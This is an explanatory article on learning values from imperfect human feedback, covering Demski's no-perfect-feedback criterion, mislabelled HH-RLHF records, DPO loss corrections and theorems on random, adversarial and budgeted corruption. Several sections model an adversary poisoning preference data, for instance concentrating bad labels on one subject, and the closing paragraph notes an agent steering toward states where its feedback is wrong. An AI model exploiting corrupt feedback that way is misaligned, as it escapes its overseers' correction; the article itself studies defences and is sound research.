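# Value learning without perfect feedback: corrupted data points and uncertain feedback

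## What the no-perfect-feedback criterion asks of a learner

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from their feedback, instead of writing the goal down in advance. Feedback can be a label, a comparison of two outputs, a rating, a demonstration, a rule or a correction, and some of it will be wrong. In *Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) asked that a learner still learn well when any one piece of its feedback may be corrupt, which is the no-perfect-feedback criterion. Demski also asked that people be able to give feedback without claiming to be certain of it.

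HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difficulty. Annotators chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant, producing 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. In one record the user has been drinking, and the annotator chose a reply that encouraged the user to "test" driving over one that advised against it and offered safe alternatives. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) report finding this record by comparing records with similar neighbours and having an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on the conflicts. They found similar errors among the training pairs, including cases where annotators preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Nothing in the data marks these labels as wrong, and standard training gives them the same weight as correct ones.

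### How a system learns from comparisons

Developers use such datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each reply a numerical score, so that the scores agree with the annotators' choices. Then they train the assistant to produce replies that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

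P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two replies to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of four points gives 98%. To find r, developers minimise a loss, a number that is small when the scores fit the choices:

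Loss for the reward model = −average of log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The average runs over all comparisons in the dataset, w is the reply the annotator chose, l is the reply the annotator rejected, and log is the natural logarithm.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the same comparisons:

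Loss for DPO = −average of log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π(w) is the probability that the language model in training gives to reply w, π₀(w) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it, and β is a positive constant that sets how closely the model stays to that copy. The expression β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] replaces r(w), so it acts as an implicit reward.

Both formulas allow for some error, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse reply a chance of winning. Under that model, mistakes should be common between replies of nearly equal quality and rare when one reply is far better. Suppose that the sensible answer to the drinker should score four points higher than the other reply. The model then gives the annotator's label a probability of under 2%, and the record contributes a loss of about 4.0, compared with about 0.02 for a correct label. Training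 can lower that loss only by narrowing or reversing the gap between the two replies.

Other records can prevent this. After Song and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on the whole of HH-RLHF, it ranked the annotator's choice higher in only 41% of the training records that Gemini had confirmed as errors, compared with 71% of a clean sample, so it had learned the opposite of the label for most of the errors. This result calls for some caution because the method had selected records that clash with their neighbours, and Gemini and the trained model may share leanings that the annotators did not have. Still, ordinary training seems to override some wrong labels, at least where correct labels on similar questions contradict them.

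Developers would not easily notice the errors that remain. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 10% of its labels at random. Their accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply gets the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu takes this as a warning about accuracy as a measure, since the average gap between the scores of good and bad replies shrinks well before accuracy drops.

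### Demski's list

Demski's subject was somewhat wider than values. He wanted machines to learn "normativity", meaning correct behaviour, or roughly what people express with the word "should". He argued that norms come out of complex negotiation between people and need not amount to maximising any set of values. The distinction matters little for the problem of bad feedback, because in either case a learner has to infer its target from fallible evidence.

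Demski ends the main part of his essay with a nine-item summary. One item is "no perfect feedback", by which he means that the system can learn "with the possibility that any one piece of data is corrupt". Two others are related. Uncertain feedback means that people can give data "in an uncertain form". They may still declare something with 100% certainty, if such certainty ever exists, but the system must be able to learn significant things without it. Reinterpretable feedback means that the system ideally has "rich hypotheses about the meaning of feedback", which it can use to identify corrupt pieces and extract whatever information imperfect ones contain. The other six items concern the absence of a perfect loss function at any level of learning and the ability to give feedback on how a system reasons.

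Demski notes that the sub-points are further desiderata in their own right, not steps towards the heading above them, so a design might go a long way towards meeting "no perfect feedback" while doing little about uncertain or reinterpretable feedback. For example, a system that collects five hard labels for each question (labels that name one answer outright) and follows the majority can tolerate a wrong label, but its annotators have no way to say "probably". Another system might accept uncertain feedback such as "90% likely to be a cat" but treat the 90% as beyond dispute, so one careless figure can still mislead it.

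Several known techniques address the uncertain form. Demski mentions soft labels, which give a probability to each possible answer, and Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence, two rules for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence. These techniques let later evidence overturn an earlier statement, but in his view they don't capture reinterpretation. A system with reinterpretable feedback might learn that a person's judgements are worse right before lunch and discount them, or that people who call something "weird" usually mean that it is unusual and sometimes mean that it is bad. If it decided that the division into fruit and vegetables was useless, it would keep what it had learned from thousands of labels that relied on that division. The general solution would be to learn a mapping from the feedback people give to what they mean by it. Reinterpretable feedback is the most ambitious of the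 three items, and Demski considered its absence a big failing of his own first design, recursive quantilizers, which also did not directly address "no perfect feedback".

### Learning without a gold standard

His main example is how people learn a language. English has correct and incorrect usage, but no available source gets it right every time. Adults make slips, so a child who copied everything would copy the slips too. Adults are better at recognising a correct sentence than at producing one, but their recognition also fails now and then. They can state some rules of grammar, but these hold in typical cases and fail in others, and much of linguistics is the search for the remaining rules. Nearly everyone still learns the language. People even have a fair idea of what it would mean to surpass them, since they could tell that a text with perfect spelling was better than their own, whereas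 a system that learned purely by imitation would reproduce their spelling mistakes.

The example lacks a gold standard, a measure that people treat as the truth when they judge other measures. This is a harder condition than ordinary noise. Suppose that annotators sometimes press the wrong key, and that a panel of experts has settled 500 of the comparisons beyond reasonable doubt. A developer can compare the two sets of labels, estimate the annotators' error rate and correct for it elsewhere. Without the panel, the developer has no basis for the correction. Suppose that 74% of the labels for a certain pair favour reply A. It could be that 74% of people prefer A and no labels were reversed, that 80% prefer it and one label in ten was reversed, or that 90% prefer it and one in five was reversed. It could even be that only 20% prefer A and nine labels in ten were reversed. The labels for that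 pair are the same in each case, so the developer needs outside information to decide between the explanations.

Demski grants that none of this is mysterious from a Bayesian point of view. The learner uses data X to learn about Y by computing P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X. But the answer is only as good as the prior, the assumptions that the learner brings to the data, including those about how labels go wrong. Learning the prior from people as well would bring human error back in, since people do not fully endorse their own reactions. Demski supposes that such imitation would get "99% of the way there", and he treats whether that is enough for safety as a separate question.

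Errors in a real dataset are hard to count because there is no set of correct answers to check against. Gemini flagged as faulty about 15% of the records that Song and colleagues drew at random, as a control, from the training part of HH-RLHF. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset, using a different standard. AI models also disagree with each other. When Song and colleagues gave 450 suspicious test pairs to three models from different companies, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. The method had selected these pairs because they looked odd, so agreement on typical pairs may well be higher.

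Some questions may have no true answer for a label to miss. One user may like a detailed reply that another finds too long, without either being mistaken. Even one person's answers may not reflect a fixed preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the stability of annotators' preferences as a core assumption of RLHF, and reports that annotators in two public datasets often scored very similar prompts inconsistently. Wu tested 50 people by asking them to choose between replies and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants did not notice 91% of 200 such swaps. One had chosen a reply explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then saw the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". The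 experiment suggests that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but it does not establish that their original choices were wrong, because the swap came afterward.

For this reason, it helps to define feedback as corrupt whenever it misrepresents what the learner uses it to infer, regardless of the cause or anyone's state of mind. Corrupt feedback can come from fatigue, dishonesty or a software bug, or from an annotator who sincerely answers a question they misread.

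### The case for the criterion, and the doubts

A follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2021), gives reasons for wanting all this. One starts from the loss function. Nobody can write down a function that captures what people care about well enough for a powerful system to optimise it safely, because optimisation exaggerates whatever the function gets wrong. Value learning is the classic response, but people also have to specify the rule by which a system learns values, and they may get that wrong too. Demski concludes that no evidence about what the system should do can be absolute. If some source of feedback could judge every case and was never wrong, disagreement with it would be a perfect loss function, so if no perfect loss function is available, neither is such a source. This argument does not rule out a teacher who is infallible about only a handful of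 cases, because that teacher would not supply a loss function for the rest.

In the earlier essay, the inference ran the other way, from the lack of perfect feedback to the lack of a perfect loss function. That inference is also sound, since anyone who had a perfect loss function could derive perfect feedback from it. The two conditions are therefore nearly equivalent. They lend each other some support, but a reader who doubts one is unlikely to accept it because of the other.

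Demski's other relevant reason is more practical. People who build and train a system will make mistakes, and the system should be able to recover from them. Some of these mistakes are wrong labels. Another kind occurs in the loss function, which often specifies precisely what its designer meant only as a rough direction toward good things. Demski argues that letting people express uncertainty helps with wrong labels, but that untangling people's systematic biases requires reinterpretable feedback. This seems to be the stronger of his two arguments, because it relies only on the observation that people err. He says the criterion is less important when the main aim is a theory of feedback on a system's reasoning.

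In June 2021, Jérémy raised several doubts in a review on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment. Writing with the approval of Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021), he first questioned the language example. He objected that language has no single correct usage: journalism and fiction treat facts differently, attempts to fix the rules of a language usually have a social or political aim, and creative or compelling writing is not an extension of good grammar. This objection weakens the example more than the criterion. If several norms apply at once, a label may be right by one and wrong by another, which gives a learner more to sort out. The review accepts the concerns about uncertain feedback as valid.

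The review's complaint about definitions is stronger. The essay never defines exactly what counts as feedback or as a process, so nobody can prove that a given system meets or fails the criterion. The review also raises the problem of infinite regress. To learn a mapping from feedback to meaning, a system needs evidence about meaning, but that evidence is more feedback, no more trustworthy than the original. On this view, the proposed solution restates the problem. If a system judged its own way of learning instead, the outcome would depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Finally, Jérémy noted that the essay presents its desiderata as useful without arguing that safety depends on them, so a reader could dismiss them as "nice to have", though he acknowledged that Demski's later post supplies arguments. He did not consider these gaps fatal in a research agenda, which is meant to set out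 open problems.

### Kinds of corruption

The complaint about definitions has a partial remedy, which is to say precisely how feedback goes wrong. Four descriptions cover most of the research.

Random flips are errors in which each label is reversed independently, with the same probability. For example, an annotator might hit the wrong key about once in twenty comparisons, whatever the replies. If a share p of people prefer reply A and the chance of a flip is ρ, the expected share of labels in favour of A is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. The margin by which A leads or trails is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. As long as ρ is below one half, the reply most people prefer still has the larger expected share, so a learner can identify it with enough labels.

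In contamination, a fixed share ε of the data is bad, and an adversary may choose which records to spoil and how. Paid reviews in an online shop are a familiar example. If two reviews in every hundred are fake, that share stays the same as more customers write reviews, and the sellers who buy the fakes will put them where they help sales most. Two per cent of the training pairs in HH-RLHF would be 3,216 records, which could do harm if they all concerned a single subject.

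A corruption budget instead caps the total number or size of the corruptions at C, however they are distributed across the data. If someone can add at most 200 forged ballots to a ballot box, the budget is 200. Those 200 forgeries would be a tenth of 2,000 votes but only a thousandth of 200,000, so a larger dataset helps, unlike under contamination.

Systematic bias consists of errors that recur in the same direction. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy will still be 50 grams off after a hundred weighings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists examples in preference data, such as longer answers looking more helpful and annotators preferring fluent answers that are wrong. The Bradley-Terry model shows why more data of the same kind does not correct the bias. Let r*(A) be the score that a reply deserves, and suppose that annotators choose as if its score were r*(A) + b × length(A),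 where b measures their bias toward long answers. A reward model with unlimited data will recover r*(A) + b × length(A), and more comparisons only make its estimate of that biased score more precise. It cannot determine from the comparisons alone whether people value length or are misled by it.

Demski's wording is ambiguous between these descriptions. "Any one piece" could mean that a single record is bad and nobody knows which, in which case a learner would pass if changing one record never moved its conclusions far. It could also mean that every record is open to doubt, so many may be bad at once. Demski's remark that no type of feedback deserves perfect trust suggests this broader reading, which requires some limit on corruption. If corruption can reverse every label, then people who want A and people who want B can produce identical datasets, and no learner could tell them apart. The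 criterion therefore remains informal until someone states what the learner can still rely on, whether that is a low error rate, an uncorrupted majority of the data, a finite limit on total corruption or an independent source that does not share the bias. Later sections discuss exact versions of the criterion that specify this in different ways.

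## Proofs about how much corrupted data a learner can tolerate

Demski asks that a system learn well even though any piece of its data may be corrupt. At least three precise conditions would fit this request. A learner is correctable if no single piece of feedback can make a conclusion immune to later evidence. It has bounded influence if one piece of feedback, however wrong, can move its conclusions only by a limited amount. It tolerates a share ε of corruption if its conclusions stay close to the truth while up to that share of the data is bad. Correctability is easy to arrange, but tolerating a share of corruption is much harder, and what can be proved depends heavily on who or what decides where the errors fall.

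### One wrong label and a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis about what people want a probability, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each new label. In the HH-RLHF example of the drinker, the true hypothesis is that people prefer the reply advising against driving, and its rival is that they prefer the reply encouraging it. The learner starts by giving them equal probability. An annotator then presses the wrong key and records a preference for the reply encouraging driving.

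If the learner assumes that labels are never wrong, the true hypothesis gave this incorrect label a probability of zero. The hypothesis's own probability therefore drops to zero and stays there however many correct labels follow, because zero times any number is zero. The next correct label will rule out the rival hypothesis as well, and Bayes' rule is then undefined because it would have to divide zero by zero. With more hypotheses, the learner would settle on whichever false one happened to fit every label, including the incorrect ones.

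If the learner instead assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, the true hypothesis assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.05 and the rival assigns it 0.95, so the odds move to 19 to 1 against the truth. One correct label on any comparison where the two hypotheses disagree moves the odds back by the same factor of 19. After eight correct labels and two wrong ones, the true hypothesis leads by a factor of 19⁶, or about 47 million.

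The assumed error rate does not have to be accurate. If 20% of labels were wrong, the learner would still reach the truth because most labels would be correct. It would be too confident, however, because the proper factor per label would be 4, which gives a lead of about 4,100 instead of 47 million. The mistakes do have to be independent. If ten annotators all misread a question in the same way, the learner would count one misunderstanding as ten pieces of evidence and lower the odds of the true hypothesis by a factor of 19¹⁰.

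The Bradley-Terry model makes a learner correctable, since it never gives any label a probability of exactly zero. It does not limit what a label can cost. If the true hypothesis puts one reply ten points ahead, a single slip by an annotator costs it a factor of about 22,000 against a rival that puts the other reply ten points ahead. A small change fixes this. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) writes out the probability of a label when each one flips with a known probability. With ρ for the flip rate and h for the lead of reply A over reply B, it is:

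P(label favours A) = (1 − ρ)σ(h) + ρσ(−h)

This probability stays between ρ and 1 − ρ, however large the lead. At ρ = 5%, no single label can reduce any hypothesis's probability by more than a factor of 19.

### Influence and breakdown point

Robust statistics, which Peter Huber and Frank Hampel helped found in the 1960s and 1970s, has standard measures of how much corrupted data can distort an estimate. Influence is how far a single data point moves the estimate. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

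Suppose four people rate a reply 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a software fault records a fifth rating as 100. The mean of the five is 25.6, far above every real rating, while the median is 7. If the fifth rating is x, the mean is (28 + x)/5, which can be arbitrarily large or small depending on x, but the median is always 7. One bad rating can move the mean arbitrarily far even among five million ratings, so the mean's breakdown point shrinks to zero as the data grow. Moving the median arbitrarily far takes three bad ratings out of five, or half the ratings in a large dataset.

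A scale that stopped at 10 would also protect the mean, since the worst possible fifth rating would raise it only to 7.6. Preference labels are limited in the same way, because an annotator can only choose A or B. But one wrong label can still do a lot of harm when little other data covers the same topic. If a dataset contains a thousand comparisons about cooking and one about driving after drinking, one wrong cooking label hardly matters, but the driving label may determine what the reward model learns about drunk driving.

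Tolerating any single corrupt point is also a much weaker guarantee than tolerating a fixed share of corrupt data. A rule that discards the highest and lowest rating and averages the rest gives 7.3 for the ratings 6, 7, 7, 8 and 100, and a single bad rating can never move its result outside the range of the honest ones. But if the 8 is also corrupted to 100, the rule averages 7, 7 and 100 and returns 38. Even among a million ratings, two bad ones can move the average arbitrarily far if they are large enough, so the share of corrupt data the rule can tolerate shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

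Bounding each record's influence only partly closes this gap. If each record can move an estimate by at most δ, then k records can move it by up to kδ. Two percent of the training pairs in HH-RLHF is 3,216 pairs, so a limit that looks comfortable for one pair is 3,216 times looser for all of them, and an adversary would choose pairs whose effects add up. On the narrow interpretation of Demski's "any one piece", a learner can therefore meet the criterion quite easily and still be fragile when many records are corrupted.

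### Random flips

Random flips are the easiest kind of error to tolerate. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official learning a rule for recognising smugglers by sight. During training, officers search every traveller and report who was smuggling. The official wants a rule that is right about at least 80% of travellers, and wants to be 98% sure that the training will produce one. If the reports are always correct and one of N candidate rules is perfect, the official can look at (1/0.2) × log(N/0.02) travellers and pick any rule that fits them all. For 1,000 candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough.

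One wrong report can wreck this method, because it may leave no rule that fits every case. Searchers sometimes miss a stash, or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent person's bag. Angluin and Laird's remedy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports. To see why it works, let ρ be the probability that a report is wrong and d the share of travellers about whom a rule is wrong. The rule disagrees with a report when the rule is wrong and the report right, or the other way round:

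Disagreement rate = d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

A perfect rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share ρ of the reports. Any other rule disagrees with more of them, as long as ρ is below one half. If 10% of reports are wrong, a rule that errs on 20% of travellers disagrees with 26% of reports, against 10% for the perfect rule. If 40% are wrong, the figures are 44% and 40%, so the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to 4. At one half the gap disappears because, as *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out, every label is then the toss of a fair coin.

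Flips at a rate of ρ multiply the gap between good and bad rules by 1 − 2ρ. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this growth rate to infinite families of rules, provided the family is not too rich. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation. However, many efficient learning methods have versions that withstand random flips, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

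Angluin and Laird also showed that a learner can estimate the flip rate from the noisy data, knowing only that it is below one half. This result assumes that one of the official's rules is perfect, so any disagreement that remains under the best rule must be error. In a preference dataset, the remaining disagreement is a mixture of taste and mistakes because people's preferences differ, and the theorem gives no way to separate them. This is why nobody could tell how many labels had flipped in the earlier example of a pair where 74% favoured reply A.

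The result also relies on independence, meaning that the official's colleagues must be equally likely to misjudge every traveller. If they always overlook smugglers in expensive suits, the rule with the fewest disagreements will overlook them too.

### Cancelling random flips in DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the same assumption to language models. They wanted a loss that gives, on average over the flips, the value that ordinary DPO would give on clean labels. Let L(w,l) be the DPO loss for a record in which reply w beat reply l, and L(l,w) the loss for the same record with the label reversed. The new loss R has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible clean label:

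(1 − ρ)R(w,l) + ρR(l,w) = L(w,l)

(1 − ρ)R(l,w) + ρR(w,l) = L(l,w)

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − ρ and the bottom one by ρ, and then subtracting, removes R(l,w) and leaves:

R(w,l) = [(1 − ρ)L(w,l) − ρL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ρ)

At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 4/3 of the loss on the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss on the reversed label. Suppose that response w is truly better and that the model puts it two points ahead. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.127 for a correct label and 2.127 for a flipped one, so it averages 0.527 when one label in five is flipped. The corrected loss is −0.540 for a correct label and 2.794 for a flipped one. At the same flip rate it averages 0.127, which equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so the corrected loss is statistically unbiased.

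The negative number is a sign of a weakness, which is that the corrected loss on a single record has no floor. As the lead of w grows, L(w,l) approaches zero while L(l,w) grows about as fast as the lead. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss on that record therefore falls by about a third of a point for every extra point of lead. If the same pair appeared thousands of times, its flipped copies would stop the fall, but most pairs in a preference dataset appear once. A flexible enough model can therefore keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by widening the gap on each record in whichever direction the label points, so developers would have to stop training early or restrain the model in some other way.

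The correction strengthens the pull of each wrong label, meaning how strongly the loss changes as the lead changes. In ordinary DPO, that pull is at most 1 and fades to zero once the model firmly agrees with the label. In the version corrected for a 20% error rate, it is 4/3 when the model firmly disagrees with the label and 1/3 when it firmly agrees. Correct labels also pull harder, and the method relies on them to cancel out the wrong ones.

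Developers also need to know the flip rate. Consider a pair on which every clean label would favour w. If the developer assumes a rate of 10% and the real one is 20%, some of the noise remains, and the model gives w a probability of 87.5% when it should be nearly certain, though it still ranks the pair correctly. If the developer assumes 20% and the real rate is 10%, the average loss has no lower bound, so even unlimited data would not stop the gap from growing. The two estimates of error in HH-RLHF given earlier are too far apart to help much here.

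An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the two weighted losses where the corrected version subtracts one from the other: (1 − ρ)L(w,l) + ρL(l,w). This loss is bounded below, but *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* notes that it is biased. On a pair where every clean label favours w and one in five labels is flipped, ordinary DPO would settle at a probability of 80% for w, and conservative DPO would settle at 68%. The conservative loss makes the model less confident but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their version was more robust than ordinary DPO and heuristics of this kind on film reviews and on HH-RLHF. Their experiments still assume that labels flip at random, which need not hold when an adversary corrupts the data.

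### Corruption that an adversary chooses

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied the worst case. Most examples are genuine, but each has probability ε of being chosen by an adversary. The adversary knows the correct rule, how often each kind of example occurs and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li chose this model because real faults can corrupt data in unpredictable ways, and they wanted a guarantee that did not rely on errors being predictable.

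The main limit is that, except for trivial families of rules, no learner can reliably get its error below a target t if the adversary controls a share of t/(1 + t) or more of the data. For a target error of 5%, the corrupted share has to stay under 4.8%, and for a target of 1%, under 0.99%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* stresses that the limit holds however much data the learner has.

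A simple version of the argument shows where the number comes from. Suppose a share t of all questions concerns one subject, and two rules give opposite answers on that subject but agree on everything else. The adversary controls a share ε of the data and fills it with wrong answers on that subject, while genuine examples of the subject make up (1 − ε)t of the data. When ε = (1 − ε)t, or ε = t/(1 + t), right and wrong answers on the subject are equally common. The adversary could have produced the same mixture if the other rule had been the true one, so the learner can't tell which rule is true. If it has to commit to one answer, it will be wrong about the whole subject in one of the two cases.

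The same percentage of bad labels thus has very different consequences:

| Share of bad labels | Random flips: data needed, relative to clean labels | Chosen corruption: error that no amount of data can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 11% |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 25% |

A learner also needs more data as the corruption approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the corruption is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of t/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D measures how rich the family of rules is. When the t/Δ² term dominates, halving Δ quadruples the number of examples needed.

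Kearns and Li also showed that, for some families of rules, simple and fast algorithms tolerate as much malicious error as any algorithm could. They concluded that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if someone can keep the error rate low.

A low overall error rate may be less reassuring for value learning than it appears. The target t is an average over all questions, and Kearns and Li remark that a learner can in effect ignore very rare examples because they contribute so little to it. If 1% of comparisons in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF were about drink-driving, an adversary with about 1,600 records could cancel out every genuine label on the subject. The resulting system might answer every question about drink-driving wrongly and still be within the bound, because it answered the other 99% of questions correctly.

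### Contaminated preference data

These theorems are about learning yes-or-no rules, whereas an RLHF system also acts on the reward it has inferred. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, claim the first proven guarantees for contaminated data in this setting. They assume an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can alter both the compared items and the labels in up to a share ε of the records.

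Given 10,000 comparisons and ε = 2%, the method first looks for the reward function and the subset of 9,800 comparisons that best fit each other. It fits a reward, sets aside the 200 comparisons that this reward explains worst, fits again to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then collects all the reward functions close to the result and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well even under the least favourable of them. This step guards against a reward that looks high only because there is little data about it.

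How much reward the attacker can make such a learner lose depends on how well the data cover the possibilities. Mandal and colleagues describe each step of behaviour by numerical features. If the comparisons vary in every combination of features, which is called uniform coverage, the loss in reward grows almost in proportion to ε. Two weaker assumptions require, in different ways, that the data cover what a good policy would do. The loss grows with the fourth root of ε under one assumption and, with a more elaborate algorithm, with √ε under the other. If ε is 1%, √ε is 10% and the fourth root is 32%. Halving a loss that grows with √ε requires removing three quarters of the corruption.

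Coverage matters for the same reason that the single label on drink-driving mattered. When the comparisons barely vary in some feature, a few records determine how much weight that feature gets, and an attacker can control all of those records.

The proofs also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the environment responds to actions in a similarly linear way, and that clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards. The developer has to supply ε, which determines how many records the method sets aside. The method leaves corrupted records in if ε is too low and discards honest ones if it is too high. Because it discards the records that fit worst with the majority, setting ε too high may well exclude people with unusual but sincere preferences.

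These bounds describe how damage grows with ε, but they don't predict its size. The √ε bound also scales with d^(3/2), among other factors. For a task with one step, 100 features and 1% corruption, √ε × d^(3/2) is already 100. Under the same assumptions, no policy can do worse than the best one by more than 20, so the bound gives no useful guarantee in this case unless the hidden constants are very small.

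Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extended the work to several agents with separate preferences. They measured how much the agents could gain if each departed alone from the learned strategies. With uniform coverage, this possible gain grows almost in proportion to ε. It grows with √ε if the data cover only a stable set of strategies and departures from it by one agent at a time. Both methods need an impractical amount of computation, and a faster algorithm reaches the √ε rate only for a looser kind of stability. Nika and colleagues kept rewards linear partly because they knew of no way to fit more complex reward models with proven resistance to corruption. The guarantees therefore do not apply directly to language models, whose developers use neural networks as reward models. R3M and Hölder-DPO, two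 robust methods that researchers have tried on language models, have their own proofs under other assumptions.

### A fixed number of wrong labels

Under a corruption budget, unlike under contamination, a learner can overcome the damage with enough data. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) considered a learner that acts over K rounds. After each round, someone compares its behavior with a fixed reference, and an adversary who has seen the honest label may flip it, but at most C times in total. The objective is the learner's average result in the worst share α of cases, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average and α = 0.2 covers only the worst fifth.

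They measure success by regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over the K rounds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, their bound is:

Regret ≤ (d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here d is again the number of features, and κ is the smallest amount by which the probability of a label responds to a change in reward. The left-hand term is the loss from learning with uncorrupted but noisy labels. The right-hand term is the added loss from corruption, which is proportional to C and does not grow with K. Over 10,000 rounds with α = 1, an adversary must flip about 100 labels before the right-hand term exceeds the left. With α = 0.2, about 45 flips are enough, because the adversary can concentrate on the rare bad outcomes that the learner is trying to avoid.

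Ni and Lai obtain this penalty by limiting how far any one label can move the learner's estimate. The learner calculates how uncertain it is about the kind of behaviour being compared. If the uncertainty is high, a wrong label could move the estimate a long way, so the learner gives that comparison less weight. It sets the weight before seeing the label, so the adversary cannot use that label to change the weight. Each flip can therefore do only limited damage, and C flips can do at most C times that limit. Bounded influence alone was too weak to protect against an adversary who corrupts a share of the data, but it gives a guarantee when the number of flips has a fixed limit.

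The proofs also assume linear rewards with known features, a known relation between rewards and labels, exact planning, and a valid upper limit on C given to the learner in advance. If the learner must also find out how its environment works, its observations of the environment must be uncorrupted. If C grows with the number of rounds K, as it would if 2% of labels were always bad, the penalty also grows with K and the average loss per round no longer shrinks.

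In simulations of 6,000 rounds with 20 flips, the weighted method's regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for the same method without weights. A learner that ignored corruption could end with less regret than the protected ones because it was less cautious, so a guarantee against the worst attack can be a poor choice for a developer who never faces one. With 80 flips, however, the range of rewards that the unprotected learner considered plausible excluded the true one at some point in all ten runs.

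### Several imperfect sources

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) worked out when it helps to collect unreliable feedback from more sources. In each of K rounds, M sources, which may be annotators, experts or AI models, compare the learner's behaviour with that of a reference policy. Each source prefers the learner's behaviour with some probability, which may differ from the probability that an ideal judge would prefer it. Shi and colleagues assume that, for each source, these differences add up to at most ω over all rounds. This limit is a corruption budget that measures shifts in probability instead of the flipped labels that Ni and Lai count.

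Their algorithm has regret of about √(K/M) + ω when it knows how the environment responds to actions. It also gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about. For K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20, again ignoring constants, the regret is 50 + 20. Going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the 50 to 10 but leaves the 20 unchanged, because adding sources averages out their independent mistakes but not a bias they may all share. If the algorithm also has to learn how the environment responds, its regret has a further term that extra sources do not reduce, since they all judge the same behaviour.

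No algorithm can avoid the ω term. Shi and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, one of which the ideal judge slightly prefers. The sources respond with fair coin tosses whichever action the learner takes. The probability of each response differs from the ideal by at most ω/K, so the total corruption over K rounds stays within the allowed ω. The learner gets no information about which action is better, and if it chooses wrongly half the time, it loses about ω/2 in total. The corruption in this example removes a weak signal without favoring the worse action.

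Pooling all the labels can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that treats every label as unbiased has regret of about ω√K, or 2,000 with the figures above, because it becomes confident in a slightly wrong estimate and keeps acting on it. This is evidence against the common practice of averaging annotators' labels and treating the result as the truth, though they built the case to be difficult.

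The learner needs an upper limit on ω, as it did on C. If the true ω is above that limit, the learner has no guarantee. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default limit, which adds little regret because the learner would have regret of that order anyway.

The theorem's guarantee is weakest for systematic bias. Shi and colleagues introduce their work with persistent differences between sources, such as differing standards for what is helpful. A source whose probabilities are off by one percentage point in every round uses up a budget of 100 in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in 100,000. The average loss per round then never falls towards zero, and Shi and colleagues state that no method can guarantee that it will unless the average mismatch shrinks. For the length bias described in the previous section to meet that condition, it would have to fade as the data grew.

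These proofs also require the corruption budget to hold whatever policies the learner tries. That is reasonable if the quality of feedback depends little on the learner's behaviour. But in a corrupt reward decision process, an agent can move to states where its feedback is wrong, so its own choices can determine how much corruption it receives.

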